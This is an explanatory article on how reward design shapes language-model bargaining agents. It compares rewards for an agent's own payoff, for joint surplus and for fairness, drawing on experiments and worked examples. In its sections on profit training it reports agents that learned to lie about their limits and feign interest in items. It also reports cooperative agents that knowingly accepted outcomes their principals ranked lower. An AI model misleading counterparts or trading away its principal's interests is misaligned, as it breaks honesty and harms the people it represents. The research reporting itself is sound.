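# Training bargaining agents on joint welfare, fairness or the Nash product

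## What a bargaining agent is trained to maximise

A bargaining agent is a computer program that negotiates for a person or organisation, called the principal, over a price, a salary or the terms of a contract. The other party, human or machine, is the counterpart. Most current bargaining agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and negotiate in ordinary sentences. For example, in *Project Deal*, announced in April 2026, the AI company Anthropic ran a one-week classified-ads market for employees of its San Francisco office, in which copies of its Claude model negotiated for both buyers and sellers. Each of the 69 participants had $100 to spend. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and in what style their agent should bargain.

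Developers usually reward bargaining agents for what their own side gets. They can instead reward an agent for what both sides get together, or for how evenly the two sides share it. A simple sale shows why this choice matters.

### One sale

A seller has a good that cost 100 and will sell it for no less, and a buyer values it at 200 and will pay no more. These limits are their reservation values, the worst prices each would accept rather than have no deal. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 200 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 100, so their gains always add up to 100. This total is the surplus, the gain over no deal that the parties have to divide. At a price of 150 each side gets 50, and at 190 the seller gets 90 and the buyer 10.

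If the buyer and seller fail to agree, neither gains anything. This pair of payoffs, (0, 0), is the disagreement point. It can be nonzero if one of them has an alternative. For example, if a second shop sells the same good for 160, the buyer can walk away and still gain 40, so the disagreement point becomes 0 for the seller and 40 for the buyer. The buyer's reservation value drops to 160, and the surplus from dealing with the first seller shrinks to 60.

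An outcome is Pareto-optimal if any change that helps one party hurts the other. In the original sale, every price from 100 to 200 is Pareto-optimal, because changing the price only shifts money between the two sides, but walking away is not. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out waste, but it doesn't determine how to split the 100.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which buyer and seller each know only their own reservation price, as is usually the case in real negotiations. They have to find out by making offers whether any price is acceptable to both. In roughly 35 per cent of the scenarios there is no such price (for example, if the buyer values the good at only 90), and the right result is no deal. Where a deal is possible, the paper measures success by surplus share, which for a buyer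 is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*), where *p* is the price paid and *b* and *s* are the buyer's and seller's reservation prices. A buyer who pays 130 in the sale above has a share of 0.7.

### Several things on the table

Two people haggling over a price can only divide a fixed total. When a negotiation covers several items that the parties value differently, the total value depends on the deal they strike. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook AI Research, introduced the common test setting for this. Two players see the same five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls, and divide them by chatting. Each player has private point values that add up to 10 for the whole pool, and both score 0 if they fail to agree.

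In one of their games, between a program and a human, the pool held three books, three hats and a ball. The program valued a book at 1 point, a hat at 2 and the ball at 1. For the human a book was worth 2, a hat 1 and the ball 1. Suppose they had shared out the pile without discussing what they liked, so that the program took two books, a hat and the ball. A swap of its two books for the human's two hats would then have helped both of them:

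| Division | Program | Human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program has two books, one hat and the ball; human has one book and two hats | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Program has three hats and the ball; human has three books | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Program has everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The two players reached the division that adds up to 13. Raising the total from 9 to 13 creates value, and negotiators call this kind of exchange of concessions across issues logrolling. Both players value the ball at 1, however, so whoever takes it gains a point that the other loses. Giving everything to the program is Pareto-optimal even though the total is lower than 13, because the program would lose points by giving any item back. When money is involved, a seller can compensate a buyer one for one. With hats and books that may be impossible, and an efficient deal need not be the one with the largest sum.

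Teachers of negotiation, including Harvard's Program on Negotiation in *Expanding the Pie*, call bargaining integrative when the parties look for swaps like this and distributive when they divide a fixed pie. *The Inherent Tension Between Value Creation and Value Claiming During Bargaining Interactions* (Craver, 2010) examines how the two interfere with each other. To find the swap, somebody has to reveal a preference for hats, and a counterpart who knows about it can demand more in return for them. Some of the programs that Lewis and colleagues trained learned a way around this, though nobody had designed it. They feigned interest in worthless items to "concede" them later. In one game, only the two hats were worth points to the program. It opened by asking for everything except the ball, gave up the books, and finished with 10 points to the human's 6. No value was wasted, because each item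 still went to the player who valued it more.

One side's score can thus improve because the total grows or because the counterpart loses, and the score alone does not show which. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language-model sellers on contracts with seven to ten issues and rewarded them only for their own side's utility. In one run with their largest model, the buyer's loss was 93 per cent of the seller's gain, and the sum of the two sides' utilities did not change detectably. Another run used the same reward but was shorter and had a learning rate three times as high. The seller gained about as much, but the buyer's loss was only 48 per cent of that gain, and the sum rose. These are single runs, so the exact split deserves little weight.

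### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by having it try actions and scoring the results. A language model's policy is the rule, stored in the network's weights, that gives every possible next message a probability given the conversation so far. For example, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a buyer by having it bargain with a language-model seller over real products from Amazon.

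Each negotiation is one episode. At each turn the buyer writes some private reasoning, a message to the seller and a formal move, such as an offer, an acceptance or a decision to quit. The episode ends when the two sides agree, someone quits or the turns run out. A few lines of code then compute the reward, a single number. For a deal, Liu and colleagues take the budget minus the price and divide it by the budget minus the seller's cost, so a buyer with a budget of 200 who pays 130 for a good that cost the seller 100 earns 0.7. The buyer earns 0 if there is no deal. If the buyer offers more than its budget, the episode stops with a reward of −1.

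Liu and colleagues then update the model using group relative policy optimisation, in which the model plays the same negotiation several times and the training program compares the results. Suppose three of four attempts end in deals at prices of 190, 150 and 130, and the fourth ends without a deal. The rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0, with an average of 0.325. The update makes the messages from the attempts that ended at 150 and 130 somewhat more probable and those from the other two somewhat less probable. The further an attempt's reward is from the average, the larger the change. Nobody rates individual moves, such as an opening offer or a concession. The next batch of episodes begins with the updated model.

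Over 60 rounds of this, the buyer's opening offers changed several times. It began by offering close to its full budget and soon learned to open very low, for a while so low that the seller kept walking away. It then raised its opening offers, and later opened low again while closing about 90 per cent of the feasible deals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion.

The designer chooses the model, the practice partner and other parts of this loop, but defines a good outcome only in the code that gives a finished negotiation a numerical score. If the designer changes that code to add the seller's gain to the buyer's, the same loop, run on the same products, trains the agent for a different goal.

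Small details of the reward code can matter as much as the broad objective. Bergemann and colleagues rewarded their models for their share of the surplus, plus points for well-formed and consistent moves. A sensible refusal and an acceptance at a loss both earned 0 for surplus. The models had first been trained to imitate transcripts of another model, which made them hold out for good terms. As sellers facing OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the larger models went from closing 97.3 per cent of feasible deals to 49.3 per cent, while their share of the surplus rose. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate to 99.0 per cent and returned the surplus share to roughly where it had started. The smaller models, as sellers, also went back to accepting loss-making prices when no profitable deal existed, in 4 per cent of such cases compared with 0.5 per cent after imitation. Bergemann and colleagues attribute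 this to the reward, because a model could earn surplus points only by closing a deal.

Tabacof and Joglekar went further and set the reward for no deal at −0.3, below that of the worst contract on offer, so their seller never had a reason to walk away. All three teams would describe their agents as trained on each agent's own payoff, but they treated walking away differently, and the reward for no deal in effect sets the agent's disagreement point.

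### Practice partners and strangers

A bargaining agent may learn tactics that work only against the partner it trained with. Lewis and colleagues found this in 2017, using networks that were tiny by present standards. They trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy's own score in negotiations with the original. They kept the original fixed because the language drifted away from human English when both models changed. The reward-trained model averaged 7.1 points against the imitation model's 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.3 points to their 5.0, and only 67.3 per cent of its conversations ended in agreement, compared with 76.5 per cent for the imitation model. The reward-trained models tended to keep rephrasing the same demand. The imitation model gave in to this more readily than people did, many of whom preferred to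 score 0 points rather than give in.

Researchers therefore distinguish self-play, which tests an agent with the partner it trained with, from cross-play, which tests it with an agent trained separately. Agents can perform much worse in cross-play even when they share the same reward. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) found that, in a purely cooperative game, agents trained with one standard method coordinated well with their own partners but failed with agents from other runs of the same method.

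Work on language models uses "self-play" more loosely, often just to mean that two copies of one model play each other. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, tested models against their own copies and against other models. The best performers in self-play seemed to help weaker partners follow the rules, even though this somewhat worsened their own results. Mixed pairs sometimes do better than matched ones. In competitive scenarios in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached a joint efficiency of 79.8 per cent together, against 63.7 and 68.2 per cent when each faced its own copy. An agent trained to bargain will probably still do worse with an unfamiliar partner. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained earned an average of 0.77 against the kind of seller used in its training and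 0.41 against GPT-5.4, a stronger model that it had not encountered in training.

### The objectives and the disputes

An own-payoff reward scores the agent on what its principal gets. A joint-surplus reward scores it on the sum, possibly weighted, of both sides' payoffs. Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty from the agent's own payoff when it gets either less or more than the other side. The Nash product multiplies the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, so a deal that leaves either of them with no gain scores zero. A conditionally cooperative agent seeks good outcomes for both sides only with counterparts who do the same.

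The appeal of looking beyond one's own payoff showed up early. Sunder and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained contract negotiators of both types and found the joint reward highest when both were prosocial. Four questions divide the supporters of these objectives:

- Can a selfish counterpart exploit an agent that gives weight to the other side, by learning its objective and adapting to it?
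- What does each objective lead an agent to do when the counterpart threatens to make failure more painful?
- Which fairness standard should the designer encode, when two agents may follow different but reasonable ones and fail to agree?
- Does the principal lose an advocate?

Stastny and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call the clash of reasonable standards normative disagreement. They describe it in terms of welfare functions, rules that score an outcome from the payoffs of all parties, such as their sum, product or minimum. Agents that share a standard may still fail to reach a deal. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that apply the same rule for dividing the surplus but have different estimates of what the good is worth, and so may never trade.

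Developers already worry about advocacy. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) cites an October 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other side. A month earlier, Anthropic employees had let agents trade books for them. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), agents told to be tough did slightly better, while some of the more cooperative ones knowingly accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

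## The case for rewarding only the agent's own payoff

An agent trained only on its principal's payoff still needs the counterpart to agree to a deal. If it earns nothing when talks fail, it has a selfish reason to offer terms the counterpart will accept.

In a simple case, the seller whose good cost 100 names one price, which the buyer can only accept or refuse. The seller does not know the buyer's limit, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. At a price of 190, the seller would gain 90 from a sale, but only one buyer in ten would accept, so it would earn 9 on average. At 150, half of all buyers would accept and the seller would earn 25 on average, the most it can expect from any price. A seller trained purely on profit should therefore learn to ask for about 150. The buyers who accept that price will gain 25 on average, even though the reward does not include their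 gains.

This kind of compromise does not maximise the two sides' combined gain. Every sale here would create value, yet half fail at a price of 150. Cutting the price to 120 would let four in five go through and raise the average total gain from 37.5 to 48, but the seller's gain would fall to 16. Some loss is hard to avoid between self-interested parties. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side keeps its limit private, no set of bargaining rules can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as background to their finding that even the strongest language models leave some gains unrealised.

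### Closing first, then charging more

Language models do learn this lesson when rewarded only for profit. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a seller to bargain with three buyers at once, with too few messages to finish every conversation. The reward for a deal was the seller's profit as a fraction of its profit at list price. The reward was 0 without a deal and −1 if the seller broke its instructions, for example by offering to sell below cost.

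In the first 12 training updates, the seller mostly learned to stop selling below cost, which it had been doing in about a quarter of its negotiations. Over the next 18 updates, the share of negotiations it closed rose from 46 to 62 per cent, at prices barely above cost. Its margins grew only after that. By update 72 it was capturing 68 per cent of the possible profit on its deals, and 97 per cent of those deals were with the buyer who had the largest budget. The seller could identify that buyer only by testing how each one responded to high prices.

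Agents trained this way now beat much larger general-purpose models at bargaining. In the same team's earlier experiment, the buyer earned nearly twice the average reward of GPT-5.4 in the same role. The better of Tabacof and Joglekar's 12-billion-parameter sellers scored 0.60, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.50 for GPT-5.6-Terra. But it had already scored 0.53 before training.

Accommodating agents don't necessarily close more deals, either. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five general-purpose models that were not trained for the task. The model that captured the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals, by opening far from its limit and then conceding gradually. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and it got the smallest share of the surplus (24 per cent) and closed the fewest deals. This is only a correlation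 across five models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did reasonably well as a seller.

### Measurement and representation

Own payoff is also easy to measure. A company that sells through an agent knows its own costs and can read the price off the contract. It usually doesn't know what the deal was worth to the buyer, and a buyer who knew that the seller's agent considered that value would have a reason to understate it. A designer can look up both sides' values in a simulation, but in real deals a reward based on both sides' gains depends on an estimate of the other side's value. The reward in the three-buyer market needs only the seller's cost and the public list price.

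Human ratings are another possible training signal, but Liu and colleagues argue that raters tend to favour agreeable language over good bargaining. The agreed price is a more objective signal.

An exact reward can still measure the wrong thing. The profit on one sale leaves out whether the buyer will come back. That profit also depends on who the agent practised with. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller model at ten times the usual learning rate, its average score rose, but mainly against a test buyer from the same model family as its practice partners.

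The remaining argument is for a division of labour in which each agent represents only its own party. If the buyer also has an agent, that agent already presses the buyer's interests and knows them better than the seller's agent does. A seller's agent that also gave weight to the buyer's gains would in effect count them twice, at the expense of the seller, the only party relying on it. This division of labour works well only if both agents can recognise a bad deal, and the experiments below suggest that this condition matters a great deal.

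### Selfish and fair agents against people

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether self-interest leads to compromise when the counterpart is a person. It used the game with books, hats and balls, and small recurrent networks like those Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017.

They blamed the stubbornness of the 2017 agents on their practice partner, the imitation model. That model was trained on human conversations, about 80 per cent of which ended in agreement, so it learned to agree to almost anything. In one conversation it accepted two books that were worth nothing to it, while the agent trained against it took 8 of a possible 10 points. An agent trained against such a partner rarely loses anything by being greedy.

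Chawla and colleagues varied two parts of the training, one of which was the reward. A selfish agent's reward was its own score, while a fair agent's was its own score minus three quarters of the gap between the two sides' scores, whichever side was ahead. Under the fair reward, winning by 10 points to 4 is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, less than the 6 from a 6–6 split.

The practice partner also varied. It could be the imitation model, a selfish agent or a fair agent. Two rewards and three partners gave six agents, each of which had roughly 16,000 practice conversations with a partner that did not change. If a conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides got 0, so a greedy agent could now end up with nothing against an uncompromising partner.

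The researchers then recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid study participants. Each person negotiated once, and each agent had 90 to 103 conversations. The table gives the average points. "Walkaways" are conversations that ended without a deal. They count as 0 points for both sides, except in the column for completed deals, which leaves them out.

| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Human's points | Agent's points in completed deals | Walkaways |
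|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 6.32 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.43 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 6.12 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 6.96 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 6.88 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 6.54 | 9.7% |

Chawla and colleagues found that, with walkaways removed, the selfish agents averaged 6.79 points and the fair agents 6.28, a statistically significant difference. With walkaways included, the selfish agents' average was slightly lower than the fair agents', but the difference was not significant.

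Selfish agents earned 6.79 points per deal but failed to reach a deal in about 18 per cent of conversations, so they averaged 5.6 points per conversation. Fair agents earned 6.28 points per deal and failed in about 5 per cent of conversations, so they averaged 5.9. Selfish agents would have come out ahead only if they had failed in fewer than about one conversation in eight, and two of the three failed far more often than that.

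The figures for completed deals also overstate the selfish agents' performance, because they exclude the conversations in which greed prevented a deal. Those failures affect the principal too, so the relevant figures are those that include them.

The best evidence for rewarding only the agent's own payoff is the selfish agent that had practised with another selfish agent. It had half as many walkaways as the selfish agent trained in the usual way, and the highest combined score with its human partners of all six agents, 12.09 points. Those partners scored more than it did. In one game, a person valued the only book at 10 points and everything else at 0. The agent first asked for the book and the ball, then proposed to take the ball and two of the three hats. It finished with 7 points and the person with 10. Chawla and colleagues compare this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because the agent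 created value for the other side even though its reward ignored that side's score.

So training against a tougher partner can do much of what a fairer reward does. It is less clear that the agent gained anything by being selfish. It scored 5.90 points, between the fair agents' 5.80 and 6.04, and with standard errors of about 0.3 these scores are indistinguishable. On the whole, people were also more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them more, although this selfish agent came close. Participants received a flat rate of $12 an hour and a chance of winning $10, so they lost very little by rejecting a poor offer. People who badly needed a deal might have accepted worse offers.

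### What profit training did to a language model

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides the main evidence from language models against the default. Its buyers and sellers haggled over cheap groceries, such as a kilogram of rice. The seller's minimum price for the rice was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so some price was always acceptable to both. In each round, both sides simultaneously sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

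They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and rewarded it with its own share of the surplus, or 0 if there was no deal. They trained only the buyer in some runs and only the seller in others, each time against an untrained opponent. In a third set of runs, one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO (described in the previous section) and a variant called CISPO, and compared each trained model with the untrained one on the same scenarios.

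Each model became better at getting a good price. When the trained agent knew both limits, as it had in training, buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45 per cent of the surplus, and sellers by 35 per cent with GRPO and 47 per cent with CISPO. In the sale with limits of 100 and 200, these shifts would be worth 45, 35 and 47.

The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the average buyer who made a deal would have been better off without one. This undermines the argument that an agent must satisfy its counterpart. The agent only needs the counterpart to accept, and the untrained buyer accepted deals that hurt it. In Liu and colleagues' three-buyer market, the simulator rejected any bid above a buyer's budget, a protection that a real counterpart may not have.

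Honesty also fell. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the conversations and rate how truthful each agent was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being open even to its own disadvantage. The untrained model scored about 2, meaning it withheld information without lying. Training lowered the score by about 0.35 for buyers and by 0.44 to 0.72 for sellers, although nothing in the reward concerned deception. Scores from a second judge model also fell. The size of the drop is less certain because judges differ on when a misleading statement counts as a lie.

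Liu and colleagues describe similar behaviour. In one negotiation, their trained buyer had a budget of $56 but offered $30, told the seller, "I can go no higher," and got the item at that price. Models can also mislead without such training. The general-purpose models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.1 and 1.4 on the same honesty scale when simply told to bargain.

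### Why failed deals are the only loss of welfare

When a model was trained as both buyer and seller, prices moved in the seller's favour instead of settling at an even split. The model also closed fewer deals with itself than the untrained model had. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that joint training reduced welfare by up to 0.14, where 1 means that the two sides together get the whole surplus. Their detailed results show that the 0.14 loss occurred when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer. When it played both sides, the largest loss was 0.08.

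When the two sides negotiate only a price, every deal produces the same total surplus, so average welfare equals the share of negotiations that end in a deal. In one condition it fell from 0.900 to 0.831 when the CISPO model played itself, so about 7 more negotiations in every 100 failed. Averaged over all negotiations in that condition, sellers gained 0.15 of the surplus and buyers lost 0.22. The difference of 0.07 is the value of the deals that no longer happened, and the other 0.15 moved from buyers to sellers.

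By the same reasoning, training only the seller could do more damage. The CISPO seller's deal rate against the untrained buyer fell by 28 percentage points when the seller knew both limits, a welfare loss of 0.28. These numbers don't measure whether profit training makes agents better or worse at finding mutually beneficial swaps, because the game has no such swaps.

The self-play result seems to conflict with the finding by Chawla and colleagues that a selfish agent became easier to deal with after practising against a selfish partner. This may be because their partner was frozen, so the learning agent could not teach it to concede and had to adapt. When both sides are learning, each can respond to the other's demands by becoming more demanding. Chawla and colleagues also tried training against a partner that changed, and found it unstable. The games differ too. When dividing books and hats,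 an agent can make concessions that give up little of its own payoff, which is not possible when haggling over rice.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not train a comparison model on joint or fair rewards, so their experiment cannot show that a model trained on another objective would have closed more deals or told fewer lies. Sunder and colleagues compared selfish and prosocial negotiators in 2018, but with much smaller networks.

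A defender of the default could also try to fix these problems without changing whose payoff counts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recommend adjusting the reward, adding honesty constraints or training against deception before anyone deploys such negotiators. An agent that loses points for false statements can still work only for its principal. Failed negotiations are harder to prevent this way. A penalty for ending without agreement, like the one Tabacof and Joglekar used, encourages the agent to close but also makes it more willing to accept terms that are bad for the principal.

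## Rewarding the sum of both sides' payoffs

A joint-surplus reward has the general form R = αR_A + βR_B, where R_A is the agent's own payoff, R_B is the counterpart's, and the designer chooses the weights α and β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives an ordinary selfish agent. With α = β = 1, the agent is fully prosocial, so a point for the counterpart earns it as much reward as a point for itself.

The main argument for rewarding the sum is that it makes it safe for players to reveal their preferences. To find the best division of the books, hats and balls, at least one player has to disclose what it likes, and a selfish counterpart can exploit that. If both players receive the sum as their reward, each does best when every item goes to whoever values it more. A player that misstated its values could only lower its own reward, by sending an item to the player who values it less.

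This argument holds only if each agent weights both sides' payoffs equally. Suppose each agent counts the other's points at half their value, and an item is worth 2 to the first agent and 3 to the second. The first agent earns 2 by keeping the item and only 1.5 by giving it up, so it still has a reason to keep the item and exaggerate its value.

### Agents that had to invent a language

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested the argument with small neural networks that started with no language. Two agents had to divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each had its own values for the three items, from 0 to 10 per piece, and could not see the other's. They took turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The turn limit varied at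 random between 4 and 10, because with a known limit one agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

The agents could have two channels. The proposal channel showed each agent the division that the other was proposing. The free-message channel carried strings of symbols that had no built-in meaning and committed the sender to nothing, which economists call cheap talk. When the proposal channel was closed, an agent had to accept or reject a division it could not see. Cao and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial pairs under each combination of channels, with 20 random seeds each. They measured the two agents' total as a fraction of the largest total possible:

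| Open channels | Selfish pair | Prosocial pair |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Free messages and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Prosocial pairs that used free messages came close to a perfect score. A separate classifier could predict the second agent's hidden values from their messages and the item pool with 81 per cent accuracy, against 20 per cent by chance. The second agent had learned to report its values, and the first to work out the best division. In one game, the first agent valued the only strawberry at 9 and the second at 10. The first agent initially proposed to keep it, but left it to the second after receiving a message. Its score fell from 44 to 35, and the total rose from 72 to 73.

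The selfish pairs mostly sent one symbol over and over, and one agent or the other took everything. They did much better when they could see each other's proposals. Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. That conclusion was too strong, because competing agents did communicate in later experiments with a slightly modified version of the game.

In the bottom row of the table, prosocial pairs reached 0.95 with no communication, so most of their advantage over selfish pairs did not come from talking. Neither agent needs to know the other's values to score nearly this high. If one asks for every item it values at 5 or more and leaves the rest, the pair will collect about 93 per cent of the maximum on average. Free messages raised the score to 0.99, but the experiment is better evidence that a shared reward stops agents from grabbing items than that it makes them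 honest.

Each of these agents had trained with a single partner. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent against a community of ten, in which either one or five members were prosocial and the rest selfish, and then tested it with the prosocial members. A prosocial agent and its prosocial partners reached 0.90 to 0.98 of the maximum, depending on the set-up. The 0.98 came from the only community that developed a language. Even there, the patterns of symbols in the agent's exchanges differed from partner to partner, as if each pair had its own code. Name tags identifying each partner had mixed results for prosocial agents but helped selfish agents, which could take almost everything from a prosocial partner.

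### The same comparison with a language model

Language models already share a language, so they do not have to invent a code. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the game with books, hats and balls. One version's reward was its own score and another's was the sum of both scores. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the conversations that had scored above average. After ten rounds, the results were as follows:

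| | Own score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in self-play | 96.4% | 91.0% |
| Pareto-optimal outcome in self-play | 46.0% | 89.6% |
| Agreement with people | 76.5% | 64.0% |
| Pareto-optimal outcome with people | 49.0% | 38.0% |

In self-play, models trained on the sum often told each other their exact point values, and nearly nine games in ten ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, one that wasted no points. The gain in points was much smaller than the gain in Pareto-optimal deals. At their best, two copies trained on the sum earned a combined 12.1 points per game, compared with 11.6 for two copies trained on their own scores. A deal that wastes even one point isn't Pareto-optimal, so the percentages make the selfish models' deals look worse than they were.

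The sum-trained model's advantage disappeared when it played with people, even though the test favored it, since those people were also playing for the joint score. This was partly because the model had learned to write long messages, which people sometimes did not read in full.

The models became more honest under both rewards. The share of messages that misstated the model's values, proposed something impossible or contradicted an earlier agreement fell from 24 to 4 per cent when the model was trained on the sum, and from 27 to 6 per cent when it was trained on its own score. Selfish training made a model less truthful in the rice-haggling experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, but these results show that it does not always do so. Liao and colleagues think their models mainly learned to follow the rules and stop making things up, and saw little sign of better negotiating tactics.

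GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison with a newer model. The 2026 bargaining models described earlier were all trained on their own side's payoff. The closest recent work is *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), in which a language model negotiates with a frozen copy of itself that has an opposing persona. The reward depends on how well their joint answer meets a collective objective, and is zero if they fail to agree. But the two copies negotiate over how to respond to a prompt, not how to divide goods or money.

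### One prosocial agent among selfish learners

A developer usually controls only one of the two agents. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked whether making that agent prosocial can benefit even a developer who cares only about the agent's own payoff.

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and gathering mushrooms. In a basic version, both get 2 if they hunt together, and a player who gathers gets 1 whatever the other does. A player who hunts alone is gored and gets a lower payoff, such as −1. More generally, a game is a stag hunt if *h* > *c* ≥ *m* > *g*, where *h* is the payoff from hunting together, *c* from gathering while the other hunts, *m* from gathering together and *g* from hunting alone. Hunting together is best for both, but learning agents often settle on gathering because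 a little doubt about the partner makes hunting too risky.

Suppose a player thinks the other will hunt with probability *p*. With the payoffs above, hunting earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average and gathering earns 1, so a selfish player hunts only if *p* is at least 2/3. A fully prosocial player maximizes the sum of both players' payoffs or, equivalently, their average, which is 2 if both hunt, 1 if both gather, and 0 if only one hunts. Hunting is then worth 2*p* and gathering 1 − *p*, so the prosocial player hunts if *p* is at least 1/3. It accepts more risk of hunting alone because it also counts the harm that gathering would do to a partner who hunts.

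Each player becomes more confident after seeing the other hunt, and less confident after seeing the other gather. If both start above their thresholds, they keep hunting, and if both start below, they keep gathering. When the starting values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two selfish learners always end up hunting from 1/9 of the starting points and always end up gathering from 4/9. If one of them is prosocial, both fractions are 2/9. From the other starting points, the result depends on who adapts faster. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in every two-player stag hunt of this kind, the set of starting points that lead to hunting grows as either player becomes more prosocial.

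Once the pair settles on hunting, the prosocial player's own payoff is 2 instead of 1, so it gains even by a purely selfish measure. In simulations of the basic game, one prosocial learner helped almost as much as two. More complicated games gave mixed results. In one, a player could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both players 2. A single prosocial agent helped there, because once one agent was waiting, the other could easily learn to wait too. One prosocial agent made little difference in another game, where a stag chased whichever agent was nearer. That agent usually learned to run away before the pair had discovered the benefit of catching the stag together.

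Peysakhovich and Lerer also point out that prosociality benefits an agent only if its partner can adapt. If the partner never hunts, the agent should gather. The condition *h* > *c* also matters because it means that a player does better by joining a cooperative partner than by exploiting one.

Some negotiations resemble a stag hunt. Two players who both disclose their preferences over books and hats will find the swap, while a player who alone discloses them may get a worse deal. But if a player does better by hiding its preferences from an open partner than by disclosing them, *c* exceeds *h* and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This is likely whenever the parties are also haggling over a price. A prosocial agent may then lose to a selfish partner.

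### A language model in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model on the sum of both players' payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting always earns a player 1 more point in the current round, but cooperating always raises the two players' total by 2, from 4 to 6 if the other cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the other defects. An agent rewarded on the sum therefore does better in any round by cooperating.

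The model was a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. In the main experiment it played against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the opponent's last move. The model learned to defect when its reward was its own payoff, but it learned to cooperate when its reward was the sum, even though the prompt still told it to aim for the highest possible score. Models first trained on their own payoff also became more cooperative when their reward was switched to the sum.

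Tennant and colleagues then tried the trained models on other games. In one, both players get 4 if they defect and only 1 if they cooperate, so a model that had learned to maximise the sum should defect. But the model trained on the sum kept cooperating almost regardless of the payoffs. It had learned the behaviour that maximised the sum in its training game, rather than how to work out which behaviour does so in other games. It may not even have learned the idea of cooperation very firmly, since the selfishly trained models looked more cooperative than the ones trained on the sum when the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table.

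Another paper, *MoralReason* (2025), argues that the training and test games are too similar to show that the training generalises. A larger model might do better. But a bargaining agent trained on the sum could pick up a similar habit. If agreeing was nearly always right in training, the agent could learn to agree readily, even to deals that create no value.

### The missing price

Rewarding the sum also leaves the choice of price open, and better training cannot fix this. In the sale with limits of 100 and 200, the two sides' gains add up to 100 at any price, so every price earns the agent the same reward.

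In the earlier example of four practice negotiations, an own-payoff reward favoured the lower prices. With the sum as the reward, the three deals, at 190, 150 and 130, would all earn the same reward, and the update would make them equally more probable. The agent learns to close deals but gets no guidance on price, so its pricing will depend on habits from earlier training and on how hard the counterpart pushes.

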